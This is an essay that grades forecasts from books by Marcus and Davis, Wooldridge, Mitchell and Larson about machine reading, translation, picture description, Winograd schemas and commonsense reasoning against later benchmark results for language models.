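Marcus and Davis also listed jobs that a machine reader could do for people. They wrote that a user might someday ask Alexa to compare how the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* cover the president, or ask whether the family doctor had missed anything in a patient's charts, "but for now that's just fantasy". Anyone can now ask a chatbot with web search to compare two newspapers and get an answer in seconds. Asking for such a comparison is therefore no longer a fantasy, but getting an answer doesn't show that the answer is good.

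For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judge how ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of more than 3,000 answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31 per cent. Major errors of accuracy, including invented details and out-of-date facts, appeared in 20 per cent. An assistant can fail this test by finding the wrong page as well as by misreading the right one, so the figures are a better measure of the whole product than of its reading.

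According to the chapter, "we can't yet automate the process of reading" contracts. Vals AI, a company that tests models, compared several legal AI products with practising lawyers in its *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025). The best products outscored the lawyers at answering questions about documents, while the lawyers did better at redlining (marking up changes to a contract). The products can read contracts well enough to be useful, so the chapter's claim no longer holds.

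A doctor sent Marcus and Davis a short dialogue in which a patient, asked about chest pain on exertion, says he was cutting the grass and felt as if an elephant was sitting on him. Marcus and Davis thought a machine would take this for rambling about large mammals unless it had already processed a lot of talk about elephants. That exception turned out to matter, because people often describe heart attacks this way and LLMs learn from a great deal of such writing.

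Van Veen and colleagues (2024, *Nature Medicine*) adapted eight LLMs to summarise clinical text, including progress notes and conversations between doctors and patients. Ten physicians compared the best model's summaries with ones by medical experts, and rated the model's as equal in 45 per cent of cases and better in 36 per cent. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of notes that an LLM had written from consultations. The clinicians found invented content in 1.47 per cent of the sentences, and classed 44 per cent of those inventions as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody caught them. The model also left out 3.45 per cent of what it should have included.

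A doctor signs whole notes, so the error rate per note matters more than the 1.47 per cent rate per sentence. If a note has 30 sentences and errors are independent, the chance that it contains at least one invention is $1 - 0.9853^{30} \approx 0.36$. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so the real share of affected notes would be lower, but still high enough that a doctor would need to read every note.

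Marcus and Davis had hoped for machines that could digest the seven thousand medical papers published each day. LLM summaries of research can go wrong more subtly, by claiming more than the source does, typically by turning "the drug was effective in this trial" into "the drug is effective". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs for this fault. Models including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

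That result counts against the view that reading is solved, because the papers' abstracts are short and a careful reader would avoid the error. It is the main reason the grade for robust reading is undecided even for basic texts. Training on human preferences may be part of the cause, since people tend to like confident answers.

Marcus still focuses on reliability. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, he blamed the chatbot's disappointing results on unreliable technology, and recalled telling the *New York Times* as much in December 2022. The evidence on summaries supports much of his criticism, but the stronger claim in the 2019 chapter, that computers were "still functionally illiterate", does not describe the systems available today.

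### Translation

Google Translate turned the French for "I eat an avocado for lunch" into "I eat a lawyer for lunch". The French word *avocat* has both meanings, and Marcus and Davis supposed that the program used the more common one because lawyers come up more often than avocados in the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. In the footnote about Google's partial fix for the electrician sentence, they predicted that such problems would continue "so long as the basic nature of the algorithm remains the same".

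It is undecided whether Google Translate's basic nature has changed, because the footnote can fairly be read either way. The old system learned from pairs of translated documents and handled text one sentence at a time, while an LLM learns mostly from text in single languages and can take in a whole document before translating. In December 2025 Google announced that it was bringing its Gemini models into Google Translate. Yet both are deep networks that learn end to end from examples, which was what the authors objected to.

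The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared translation systems every year since 2006. The organisers gather fresh texts, and people who know both languages judge the translations. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose LLM, came first in nine of the eleven language pairs that people judged. Kocmi and colleagues (2024) subtitled their report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet".

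A year later, Kocmi and colleagues (2025) used the subtitle "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". They had deliberately chosen harder passages and given the systems whole documents of several paragraphs. Teams could enter any of 30 language pairs, and professional annotators judged about half of these. For most of those, the annotators highlighted each error, marked it as minor or major, and then scored the passage. The organisers would hardly have needed harder texts if systems still made errors as basic as the one that had lawyers served for lunch. The claim that translation breaks down wherever it needs understanding is out of date for ordinary prose between widely used languages.

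Wooldridge set a harder test, which he called "an unreasonably difficult problem". He gave the 2019 version of Google Translate the first paragraph of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, in which a man falls asleep over a book and half-wakes believing he has become its subject. In the translation, which Wooldridge quotes in full, the phrase about the candle going out lost its verb and became "when my candle, my eyes would close". The narrator wants to put the book down, *poser le volume*, but the program produced "ask the volume", presumably because French speakers also use *poser* for asking a question. What the book was about became "what spoke the book", which turns the book from the verb's subject into its object.

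Wooldridge thought a translator also needs to know that people then read by candlelight, who François I and Charles V were, how French novelists of the time wrote, and what preoccupied Proust. "A neural net of the type used in Google Translate has none of that," he wrote. That was accurate at the time, but it does not apply to LLMs, whose training text covers all of these subjects. Whether that knowledge shows in the prose of their translations is a harder question.

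Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, compared published human translations of literary paragraphs with the output of nine machine systems, using more than 2,000 translations across four language pairs. The results depended heavily on how the translations were judged. When students marked individual errors, the usual method for non-literary text, they ranked the human version above the best LLMs only about 42 per cent of the time. When students chose the best and worst versions, they preferred the human one about 82 per cent of the time, and professional translators who scored the passages as wholes did so about 94 per cent of the time. The professionals noticed that the LLMs translated more literally and with less variety, which counting errors misses.

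By 2024, machines could translate literature without glaring mistakes, but professionals still much preferred human translations. The best LLM in that comparison is more than two years old, so whether a machine can "properly translate Proust" in October 2026 is still unknown. A fair retest would need a novel that nobody has translated before.

Mitchell's doubt about human-level translation and reading is even harder to grade, because it covered only machines that learn from online data alone. Current models have had other training too, so their success would not strictly refute her. Ordinary translation is close to the human level, but literary translation and book-length reading fell short of it in the tests above. Such failures would not vindicate her until someone tests the best current systems.

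Wooldridge was optimistic about translation in general. In the introduction to his American edition, which Macmillan has put online, he forecast "high-quality real-time spoken-word language translation" within the next decade, or by about 2030. In September 2025 Apple released live translation through its earphones, and Google offers similar features. How well these work across languages and in noisy rooms needs to be tested.

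### The Doctor Who photograph

Wooldridge attributed CaptionBot's recognition of Matt Smith in the family snapshot to its training, which had included many pictures of the actor with his name. The program did not infer, as a person would, that the rolled-up paper in Smith's pocket was probably a script and that a film crew must be nearby.

Other accounts of Wooldridge's book make clear that he meant this as a general limit. *Can a machine think?* (Curtis, 2020), a review for *Physics World*, reports that machines could not understand a story well enough to answer questions about it or interpret "what's really happening in a picture", and that these abilities were "far from being replicated". *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (Bodmer, 2022) describes a chart near the start of the book that ranks tasks by difficulty, from arithmetic through complex games and driverless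 cars to human-level general intelligence. Because the wording is the reviewers', it is enough to grade the description of what machines could not do, but not how far off Wooldridge thought those abilities were.

Davis agreed about pictures in a chapter for the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, published in 2021, a year after GPT-3 appeared. He wrote that AI systems were "nowhere near human abilities" at identifying activities in still photographs, or the relations between objects in them. He thought machine translation between the major European languages, Japanese and Chinese was "generally fine", but called a system that could actually understand a text "a distant goal".

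Four years later, in *CapArena*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the better of two detailed descriptions of the same picture. Some descriptions were written by people and others by models. Over more than 6,000 votes, the leading models, including GPT-4o, matched or beat the human writers. The votes measure preference, so a fluent description with a small mistake can win. Still, these models are far better than CaptionBot, and I would grade the claim as overtaken.

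The models have odd gaps all the same. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models Are Blind*, gave four leading models seven tasks that people find trivial, such as saying whether two circles overlap or counting the times two lines cross. The models averaged 58 per cent. Drawing is a separate skill from describing, and Davis's index includes a December 2024 report with Marcus on image generators' "persistent trouble with compositionality and parts", titled *Don't Ride This Bike!*

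Like Siri, some models that work with pictures have trouble with "not". In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) tested models that match pictures to captions by comparing vectors, much as Talk to Books matched questions to sentences. When asked to find a picture without some object, these models often did no better than chance. Chatbots work differently, and because they can now filter a list with a short program, Siri's mistake is dated, at least as a criticism of assistant products.

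CaptionBot's one real success was naming a person from their face, which later systems often avoid on purpose. For privacy reasons, OpenAI trained the 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures to refuse most such requests. Such a model might describe the scene far better than CaptionBot but decline to say who is in it.

Wooldridge added that a viewer's understanding depends on experience of the world, such as having watched the programme with their children or been frightened by its monsters. He said this did not prove that AI could never understand. His argument also includes no test that a machine could pass or fail.

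| Claim | Kind | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI can reliably answer questions like those about the wallet (Marcus and Davis) | Description | True when written but overtaken | Two of four right in 2018; GPT-4o nearly perfect on short texts that need an unstated fact |
| Robust machine reading is "a fairly distant prospect" (Marcus and Davis) | Distance | Undecided | Strong on short questions; overstated summaries, and 55.8 per cent of pairs on new novels |
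| Nobody can ask a deep-learning system what would have happened otherwise (Marcus and Davis) | Method | Failed | LLMs accept any question about a story |
| Assistants overlook the word "not" (Marcus and Davis) | Description | True when written but overtaken | A chatbot with tools can filter a list; no published rerun of the request itself |
| Comparing two newspapers' coverage is "just fantasy" (Marcus and Davis) | Description | True when written but overtaken | Public assistants do it, with significant problems in 45 per cent of news answers |
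| Machines cannot read contracts or doctors' notes (Marcus and Davis) | Description | True when written but overtaken | Legal products beat lawyers on document questions; physicians rated most clinical summaries equal or better |
| Translation breaks down where it needs understanding (Marcus and Davis) | Description | True when written but overtaken | LLMs' results at WMT in 2024 and 2025; no published rerun of the *avocat* sentence |
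| Translation errors will persist while the algorithm's "basic nature" does (Marcus and Davis) | Conditional forecast | Undecided | Two fair readings of "basic nature" |
| Translation programs cannot properly translate Proust (Wooldridge) | Description | Undecided | Professionals preferred human literary translation about 94 per cent of the time, against 2024 models |
| Machines cannot interpret a photograph (Wooldridge, as Curtis reports) | Description | True when written but overtaken | Leading models matched human writers in *CapArena* |
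| High-quality live speech translation within a decade (Wooldridge) | Forecast of arrival | Undecided | Products on sale since 2025; due by about 2030 |
| Human-level translation and reading are "extremely unlikely" from online data alone (Mitchell) | Method | Undecided | Mixed results, from models that also learned from human judges |
| Understanding a picture rests on experience of the world (Wooldridge) | None | Not gradable | No observable test |

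## Claims about common sense

Marcus and Davis concluded their chapter *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* by arguing that computers can't read because they lack "even a basic understanding of how the world works". People use that understanding to read even simple sentences, such as "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer". "She" could grammatically refer to either woman, but everyone takes it to mean the aunt, usually without noticing the ambiguity. If the sentence ends "but she didn't get an answer", "she" refers to Elsie.

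On their account, a reader needs two pieces of background knowledge to get this right. One is that in a phone call, one person calls and another answers or doesn't. The other is a principle, often credited to the Oxford philosopher H. P. Grice, that people try to say something new. A reader already knows that Elsie made the call, so nobody would bother to add that she didn't answer it.

Marcus and Davis accepted that word statistics could settle some ambiguities. For example, "on the phone" usually means making a call and hardly ever means on top of the handset. But they thought there was often "no way to resolve a given ambiguity without actually understanding what is going on", and gave Elsie's sentence as an example. They wrote that "Deep learning can't even begin to tackle this sort of problem" and that nothing else had really worked either.

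### A test made of pronouns

The two Elsie sentences form a Winograd schema, a pair that differs by only a word or two that changes what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from Terry Winograd, a computer scientist whose 1972 thesis contained a famous pair in which city councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. In 2010 Levesque proposed using such pairs as a test for AI. Davis wrote most of the published examples, and Commonsense Reasoning, the website that promotes the test, lists Marcus among the people who developed it.

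Levesque proposed the Winograd schema as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine that passes if the judge can't tell it from a person. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2023), in *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*, point out that the Turing test rewards deception, because a machine has to lie when the judge asks how tall it is. A Winograd schema has one right answer that anyone can check.

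*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2022) recounts the history of the test and sets out the rules for a valid pair of sentences. Both sentences must sound natural, and a reader should easily see what the pronoun refers to. The meanings of single words must not give the answer away, which rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant. Knowing which words tend to occur together must not be enough either. That rules out a sentence about a racecar that zoomed by a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. In the best-known valid example, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because it's too large in one sentence and too small in the other.

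To run the test, an examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. A program that ignores the changed word, for instance by always choosing the nearest noun, will be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so it scores about 50 per cent. People got 92.1 per cent of 143 sentences right in one study, and 86.5 per cent of the standard set of 273 in another, whose method was not described.

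### How the test fell

In 2016 the software company Nuance Communications sponsored a contest with a $25,000 prize for a program that came close to human accuracy. Lo and colleagues put human accuracy at 92 to 96 per cent. The best of the six programs entered scored 58 per cent in the qualifying round, which consisted of 60 pronoun problems without the paired sentences. Nuance withdrew the prize in 2018 without a winner.

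Language models soon did better, and testing them is simple. A researcher writes the sentence twice, once with "the trophy" in place of "it" and once with "the suitcase". The model assigns a probability to each version, token by token, and the likelier version counts as its answer. The test includes no rules about trophies or containers, so the model can only draw on what it learned from text.

Kocijan and colleagues collected the scores. Those from 2018 onwards are for the standard 273 sentences.

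| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best contest entry (60 pronoun problems) | 58% |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules that look up knowledge | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Small language model built for the purpose | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, with no extra training | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on about 40,000 similar problems | 90.1% |
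| May 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

The page proofs of *Rebooting AI* are dated 16 May 2019, and the book went on sale that September. Three months before the proofs, GPT-2 had scored 70.7 per cent on the 273 questions of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Guessing would give 50 per cent, with a standard error of about three points, so the score was not luck. In the summer between the proofs and publication, RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, scored 89 per cent on a related set whose test sentences came from schemas that Davis had never published.

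Marcus and Davis had called Winograd schemas one of the most challenging tests available for machines, so the schemas are a fair test of their verdict on deep learning, and the verdict failed it. It was already too strong when they wrote it, because a deep-learning system had begun to solve the schemas, and two months after publication another had nearly solved them. The weaker claim that deep learning "often gets it wrong" would have been accurate in May 2019. Memorization alone can't explain the result, because RoBERTa could not have learned the unpublished sentences from the web.

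RoBERTa reached 90.1 per cent only after extra training on WinoGrande, a collection of problems that online workers had written in the style of Winograd schemas. This could be seen as coaching for the test. GPT-3 came within two points without it, although its training text came largely from the web, where the 273 sentences had been available for years.

### What Davis and Marcus made of it

Kocijan and colleagues accept that machines have largely overcome the challenge as Levesque formulated it. They had wanted a test that people would find easy, that anyone could mark, and that would measure common sense. They now think it met the first two aims but did not measure common sense.

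One reason is that some of the sentences contain unintended clues. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or, in the other version, removed. People repair roofs and remove fallen trees, so the words alone nearly give the answer. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273, too few to explain the scores by themselves. A program that got all 37 right and guessed at the other 236 would average $(37 + 118)/273 \approx 57$ per cent, about the same as the hand-written rules scored in 2018.

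The broader critique they cite is more serious. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed the apparent progress to lax scoring, unintended clues in the problems, and knowledge that had leaked from very large training sets. When they corrected for these, existing models scored considerably lower. But Elazar's group studied models that had received extra training on pronoun problems, as Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge, so its analysis does not cover models like GPT-3 used without that training.

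Kocijan and colleagues also doubt that models can apply this knowledge elsewhere. An object that doesn't fit in a container won't fit in a smaller one, whether it is a trophy in a suitcase, milk in a bottle or a picture on a page. People use this fact to follow a story, load a van or write a program for a robot, but a model that gets the trophy sentence right may be unable to use it for anything else. Models that chose the right pronoun often couldn't pick out the right explanation for their choice. The schemas also cover only part of everyday knowledge. Just one depends on what people believe about other people's beliefs, and hardly any involve practical crafts such as knitting.

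In *Rebooting AI* (2019), Marcus and Davis argued that resolving a pronoun like the one in their sentence about Elsie requires understanding the situation, and that deep learning therefore could not do it. Deep-learning systems later resolved such pronouns. Either those systems have some of that understanding, in which case the book was wrong about deep learning, or they resolve pronouns without it, in which case the book was wrong that the task requires it. Kocijan and colleagues take the second view, writing that it was a mistake to assume a program needs commonsense knowledge for this task just because people seem to use it. Anyone who shares Sutskever's view that good prediction requires a model of the world would take the first.

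The people who set the test had been warned about its weakness long before any machine did well on it, which counts against the suspicion that they moved the goalposts afterwards. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, emailed Davis to predict that "very smart engineering types" would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of sentence and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, remarked that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, given the right resources. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5 per cent. Davis, Marcus and their co-authors quote these warnings and say they proved correct.

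WinoGrande was meant to be a harder replacement for the original Winograd schemas, but language models soon came close to human scores on it. In MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language*, Yejin Choi, who led the project, called high scores on the original schemas a "data-set-specific achievement" and hoped that the new test would encourage researchers to look beyond deep learning. After extra training, RoBERTa scored 79.1 per cent on WinoGrande in 2019, and another language model reached about 91 per cent by 2021, against 94 per cent for people. Davis had complained at the start that many of the new sentences were "seriously flawed". One of them gives away its answer by saying that a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because something is square.

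### Grape juice and a bathing suit

Kocijan and colleagues suggested letting systems answer in their own words, which makes marking harder. Davis and Marcus had already tried this with GPT-3. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them in August 2020. Each prompt gave the start of an everyday situation for GPT-3 to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold has absent-mindedly poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it and added, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half and removing the top half.

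In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) report 157 runs of about 80 prompts, most of which they ran twice. They marked 71 runs as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They call these numbers "essentially meaningless", which is reasonable, because they had written the prompts to be difficult, tried them on a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones the game handled sensibly. The results show that GPT-3 often failed on prompts chosen to make it fail, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use.

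In June 2022 Davis and Marcus repeated their 2020 test of common sense on a newer version of GPT-3. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports that, in 80 runs, 50 per cent of the answers were successes, 40 per cent were failures and 10 per cent were flawed, compared with 45, 45 and 10 per cent in 2020. They found the new answers less bizarre and more likely to stick to the subject, but the score only slightly better.

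Davis and Marcus counted an answer as a success only if it had no errors of content and no serious faults of style. In one prompt, a woman meets a friend who has to give away a dog because someone called Katie is allergic to it. GPT-3 sensibly had the woman adopt the dog, but they failed the answer because it ended with the dog and Katie becoming best friends. They also failed an answer that told a diner without a spoon to ask the waiter for one, because it went on to suggest a fork. This strict standard is defensible for a system that people might rely on, but it penalises long answers, which have more room for a mistake. Davis and Marcus, who were also the model's best-known critics, had to make some debatable calls, such as counting as a success a story in which a frustrated cat starts asking the mouse for advice.

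The two totals are hard to compare because the runs used different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature 0 a model always takes the most probable next token, and at 0.7 it quite often takes another one. In 2020 most prompts ran once at 0 and once at 0.7, and in 2022 they ran only at 0.7. On the first 22 prompts in the published lists, from bleach in cranberry juice to a dog chasing a hare, GPT-3 succeeded in 2020 on 14 at temperature 0 and on 2 of the 21 it attempted at 0.7. The 2022 version succeeded on 8 of the 22 at 0.7.

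On these prompts, the newer model did far better than the old one at a similar level of randomness, but worse than the old one did at its most predictable setting. The overall totals average out these two differences. These prompts are only about a quarter of the list, and the 0.7 runs differed in other settings too, so the improvement can't be safely quantified, though it was probably larger than five percentage points between similar settings. The marking also changed. In 2020 Marcus and Davis did not penalize GPT-3 for repeating part of the prompt, but in 2022 they marked at least two such answers as flawed.

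The lost-wallet scene from *Farmer Boy* was also on the 2022 list, as a story to continue and without the five questions. The model's continuation, in which a Mrs Thompson came running from the kitchen and the wallet then turned up on a shelf, was a failure. But the model succeeded on all three versions that Davis and Marcus had written with new names and a different sum of money. A model that relied on having memorised the book should have succeeded on the original and failed on the new versions.

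Other near-identical prompts produced different results. When asked how to post an eight-inch china plate with only a box measuring five inches by five by two, the model first recommended a bigger box. For an eight-inch piece of beautiful fabric and the same box, it suggested folding the fabric, rolling it up and cutting it into a square. Kocijan and colleagues worried about this kind of patchy knowledge of containers.

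### Alexander's six prompts

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, had argued earlier in 2022 that AI was on a clear path to human level. To support this, he tried six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 on the newer version. He counted four answers as right, one as questionable and one as wrong.

Davis and Marcus objected that he had picked only old failures, so his test could show improvement but never deterioration. As an example of deterioration, they cited a question about how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join. GPT-3 answered it correctly in 2020 but gave the wrong answer of five in 2022.

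Some arithmetic supports Davis and Marcus. Suppose a model hasn't improved and gets each prompt right half the time, at random. If it were retested on six prompts it had failed once, it would get three right on average, and four or more about a third of the time ($22/64 \approx 0.34$). Alexander's result could therefore have occurred without any progress, although there had been some. Davis and Marcus's own selection had a milder form of the same bias, because they had dropped the prompts that a version of GPT-3 could already handle, but they disclosed this.

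The two sides also marked answers differently. In one of the six prompts, a defence lawyer with a stained suit decides to go to court in a stylish French bathing suit. Alexander got almost the same answer as Davis and Marcus, about extenuating circumstances, and gave it half a mark. Davis and Marcus gave theirs no marks because it added that a court might let lawyers dress down in hot weather.

### New lists, newer models

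Marcus has kept publishing questions that the latest model gets wrong, and the next model has usually answered most of them correctly. He published questions that GPT-2 had failed in January 2020, and GPT-3 later got most of them right. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, one user gave it fifteen prompts that GPT-3 had failed and reported that it answered them all correctly. Early in 2025 Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of American states with their populations and incomes, and it omitted some states. Another user gave the same request to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which listed all fifty.

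Some people suspected that GPT-4 had simply learned the published prompts. Marcus's examples were well known at OpenAI by then, and outsiders can't rule this out because the company does not publish its training data. Web pages about the failures would have done little to teach the model the right answers, since they showed the prompts next to GPT-3's wrong ones. Training it on correct answers written by OpenAI's staff would have worked very well. The best check is to change the prompts slightly, and someone who tried this with a couple of them found that GPT-4 did just as well.

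A reader commenting on deBoer's blog post *ChatGPT and Winograd's Dilemma* wrote that ChatGPT could handle the famous Winograd schema because it had "heard the answer before", but that it failed on new ones. The reader's example, a sentence about a ball that breaks a table, came from someone else's post on Mastodon. A single failure of this kind is weak evidence.

This exchange can't settle how good the models are. Marcus searches until he finds failures, so his lists show that failures exist but not how common they are. Because the lists contain only failures, rerunning them can reveal only improvement. A defender of Marcus could argue that the same kinds of question, about physical objects, bodies, and other people's reactions, will keep causing trouble even if models answer these particular ones correctly. That may be right, but testing it would require writing new questions of each kind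 every year and giving them to both people and models, which neither side did with these prompts.

### What Davis tested next

Davis's public index lists no third run of the 80 prompts, and none of its titles after June 2022 is about typed questions on everyday situations. The entries for 2024 and 2025 cover metre and rhyme, and an early version of o1 on mathematics and science problems. An entry from July 2025 covers three variants of ChatGPT on twenty handmade problems from school and first-year university mathematics. The same month, he reran his tests of image generators on unusual objects and body parts.

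Those pictures come closest on the list to testing physical common sense, because someone who knows what the parts of a bicycle do would not draw one that nobody could ride. But they test image generators, and the books' claims were about language. Davis may have moved on to newer subjects because the models stopped failing on simple stories, or because he found those subjects more interesting. The critics' series on everyday reasoning in text ended nine months before GPT-4, and the reruns by GPT-4's admirers were informal.

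### Grades

In *AI's hardest problem?*, an extract from *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis wrote that "neither classical AI nor deep learning has made much headway" on common sense. This was fair up to 2018, when the best systems did barely better than chance on Winograd schemas. Because of the word "much", it was still fair in early 2019. It doesn't fit models that could answer all fifteen prompts chosen because their predecessor had failed on them, since that is headway even if the models are unreliable.

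Levesque's worry about rare events is harder to grade. He thought training data would not cover situations like the lawyer in the bathing suit, and in 2022 a model trained on data partly handled that case. But his claim concerns the whole long tail of odd cases, and a few dozen prompts test only a small part of it. Grading the claim would require comparing models with people on a large number of unfamiliar situations.

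GPT-3's score on the Winograd sentences is better evidence about Mitchell's claim than anything a current chatbot does, because her doubt was about learning from online data alone and the original GPT-3 learned only from text. It scored 88.3 per cent, close to the human results. Working out pronouns is a small part of reading, so the grade remains undecided, but this result counts against her claim.

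Many of GPT-3's mistakes were ones no person would make, such as predicting that someone would die from drinking grape juice. This fits Shane's forecast that AIs would lack a humanlike understanding of the world, and sceptics can also cite odd mistakes by later models. But she didn't specify in her forecast which mistakes, or how many, would show that an AI lacked this understanding.

| Claim | Kind | Grade | Deciding evidence |
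|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning "can't even begin" to resolve pronouns like Elsie's (Marcus and Davis) | Description and method | Failed | GPT-2 scored 70.7 per cent before the book's proofs; RoBERTa scored 90.1 per cent two months after publication |
| Such pronouns often cannot be resolved without understanding (Marcus and Davis) | None | Not gradable | Depends on whether the models that resolve them understand; Davis and Marcus gave up the assumption in 2022 |
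| Neither classical AI nor deep learning has made "much headway" on common sense (Marcus and Davis) | Description | True when written but overtaken | Near chance in 2016; GPT-4 reportedly right on fifteen prompts that GPT-3 had failed |
| Learning from masses of data will not cover unforeseen situations (Levesque) | Method | Undecided | Models improved on strange prompts; no comparison with people on rare events |
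| Human-level reading is "extremely unlikely" from online data alone (Mitchell) | Method | Undecided | GPT-3 at 88.3 per cent on pronouns with no other training; pronouns are a small part of reading |
| AIs will lack a humanlike understanding of the world "for the foreseeable future" (Shane) | Distance | Not gradable | No observable test |

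## Claims about reasoning and abstraction

Marcus and Davis thought that machines lacked everyday knowledge. Larson, in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, thought that they also lacked a way of reasoning that philosophers call abduction, and that nobody knew how to program it. If he was right, scaling could never have given machines this ability, so his claim is stronger than the others in the ten books.

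### Larson's argument

In the FARSIGHT interview *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, Larson used wet streets to explain deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and its conclusion must be true if the rule and the case are true. If rain makes streets wet and it is raining, the streets are wet. Induction uses past cases to predict new ones. If the street has got wet every time it rained, it will probably get wet next time. Abduction looks for a cause that would explain an observation. If the street is wet, perhaps it has been raining, because rain would make it wet.

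Abduction, such as inferring rain from wet streets, is logically a fallacy, because other things also make streets wet. Larson mentioned a broken fire hydrant, and said that people keep correcting their guess as they see more. TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, a 2021 review of the book, extends the example to someone who steps outside and sees a wet road, rules out rain because the sun is out and the pavement is dry, and then notices a parked road-washing tanker. Larson writes that people guess "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities", almost none of which ever cross their minds.

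His argument has five steps:

1. General intelligence needs abduction, and understanding ordinary language needs it most of all.
2. AI has only ever used deduction, in programs that follow hand-written rules, and induction, in programs that learn from data.
3. The three kinds of inference are formally distinct, so no mixture of deduction and induction adds up to abduction.
4. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
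5. Faster computers, more data, and hybrids of rules and learning will therefore not produce general intelligence. Someone has to come up with a theory of abduction first.

Larson did not think the goal impossible. Nature had produced general intelligence, he told FARSIGHT, so people should eventually manage it too.

A reviewer for the Independent Institute objected that philosophers still disagree about what abduction is, and that Larson uses the word so broadly ("inference that sits at the center of all intelligence") that the first step of his argument is almost true by definition. The reviewer also thought Larson had shown abduction to be very hard to program but had given no solid reason to think it impossible.

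For LLMs, the argument is weakest in the move from step 3 to step 5. Step 3 is about forms of argument, while the conclusion is about what a trained system can do. A network learns by induction, but it doesn't follow that every calculation the trained network performs is an induction. As with the car that would not start, a network that has to predict the last page of a detective story will do better if its parameters reflect how clues point to a culprit. Engineers can train such a network without a theory of how it does this.

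Larson told TechTalks that with learning methods "the inferences have to be in the data, so to speak", whereas people often draw conclusions that no past data contain. His argument can be tested, because if he is right, a language model should fail to explain things when the explanation could not have been in its training data.

### What Larson conceded

In a FARSIGHT interview some time after the summer of 2022, Larson still accepted Turing's test of conversation and said that no computer could yet converse with understanding. He thought language models could not tell a person riding a horse from a horse riding a person.

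Larson spoke at the Stevens Institute of Technology on 4 October 2023, at the invitation of the science writer John Horgan. According to Horgan's *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype* (2023), Larson said that ChatGPT had surprised him. He said it had cleared language-processing hurdles that he had predicted in his book "wouldn't be solved soon", and that it could easily pass the Turing test unless the questioner knew how to trip it up. Larson made a similar concession in *After AI* (2026), where he complained that Anthropic had taken a copy of his book for training, but added that the company had then "impressively" gone about answering the hard language questions he had posed in it.

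Those questions are a weak test, because a model trained on the book may have seen the answers. Still, by Larson's own account, the forecast that the hurdles would remain has failed, and it failed quickly, since ChatGPT came out the year after the book.

In April 2021, Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?* quoted William Dembski, who summarised the book as showing that machines do "no better than chance" on Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. If Dembski, a friendly reviewer, reported the book correctly, this description was already out of date when the book came out, because RoBERTa had scored 90.1 per cent on the schemas in November 2019.

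Larson stood by the theory. He told his audience at Stevens that ChatGPT was probably a dead end on the way to superintelligence. People make mistakes too, he said, but ChatGPT "occasionally becomes a completely insane thing". He called this flaw "fatal" because nobody can predict which questions will cause it, so nobody can trust the system with crucial tasks. He gave the example of a woman who was suspended from her job and came back minutes later with a gun. ChatGPT correctly linked the two events, but it also tended to invent links between unrelated events.

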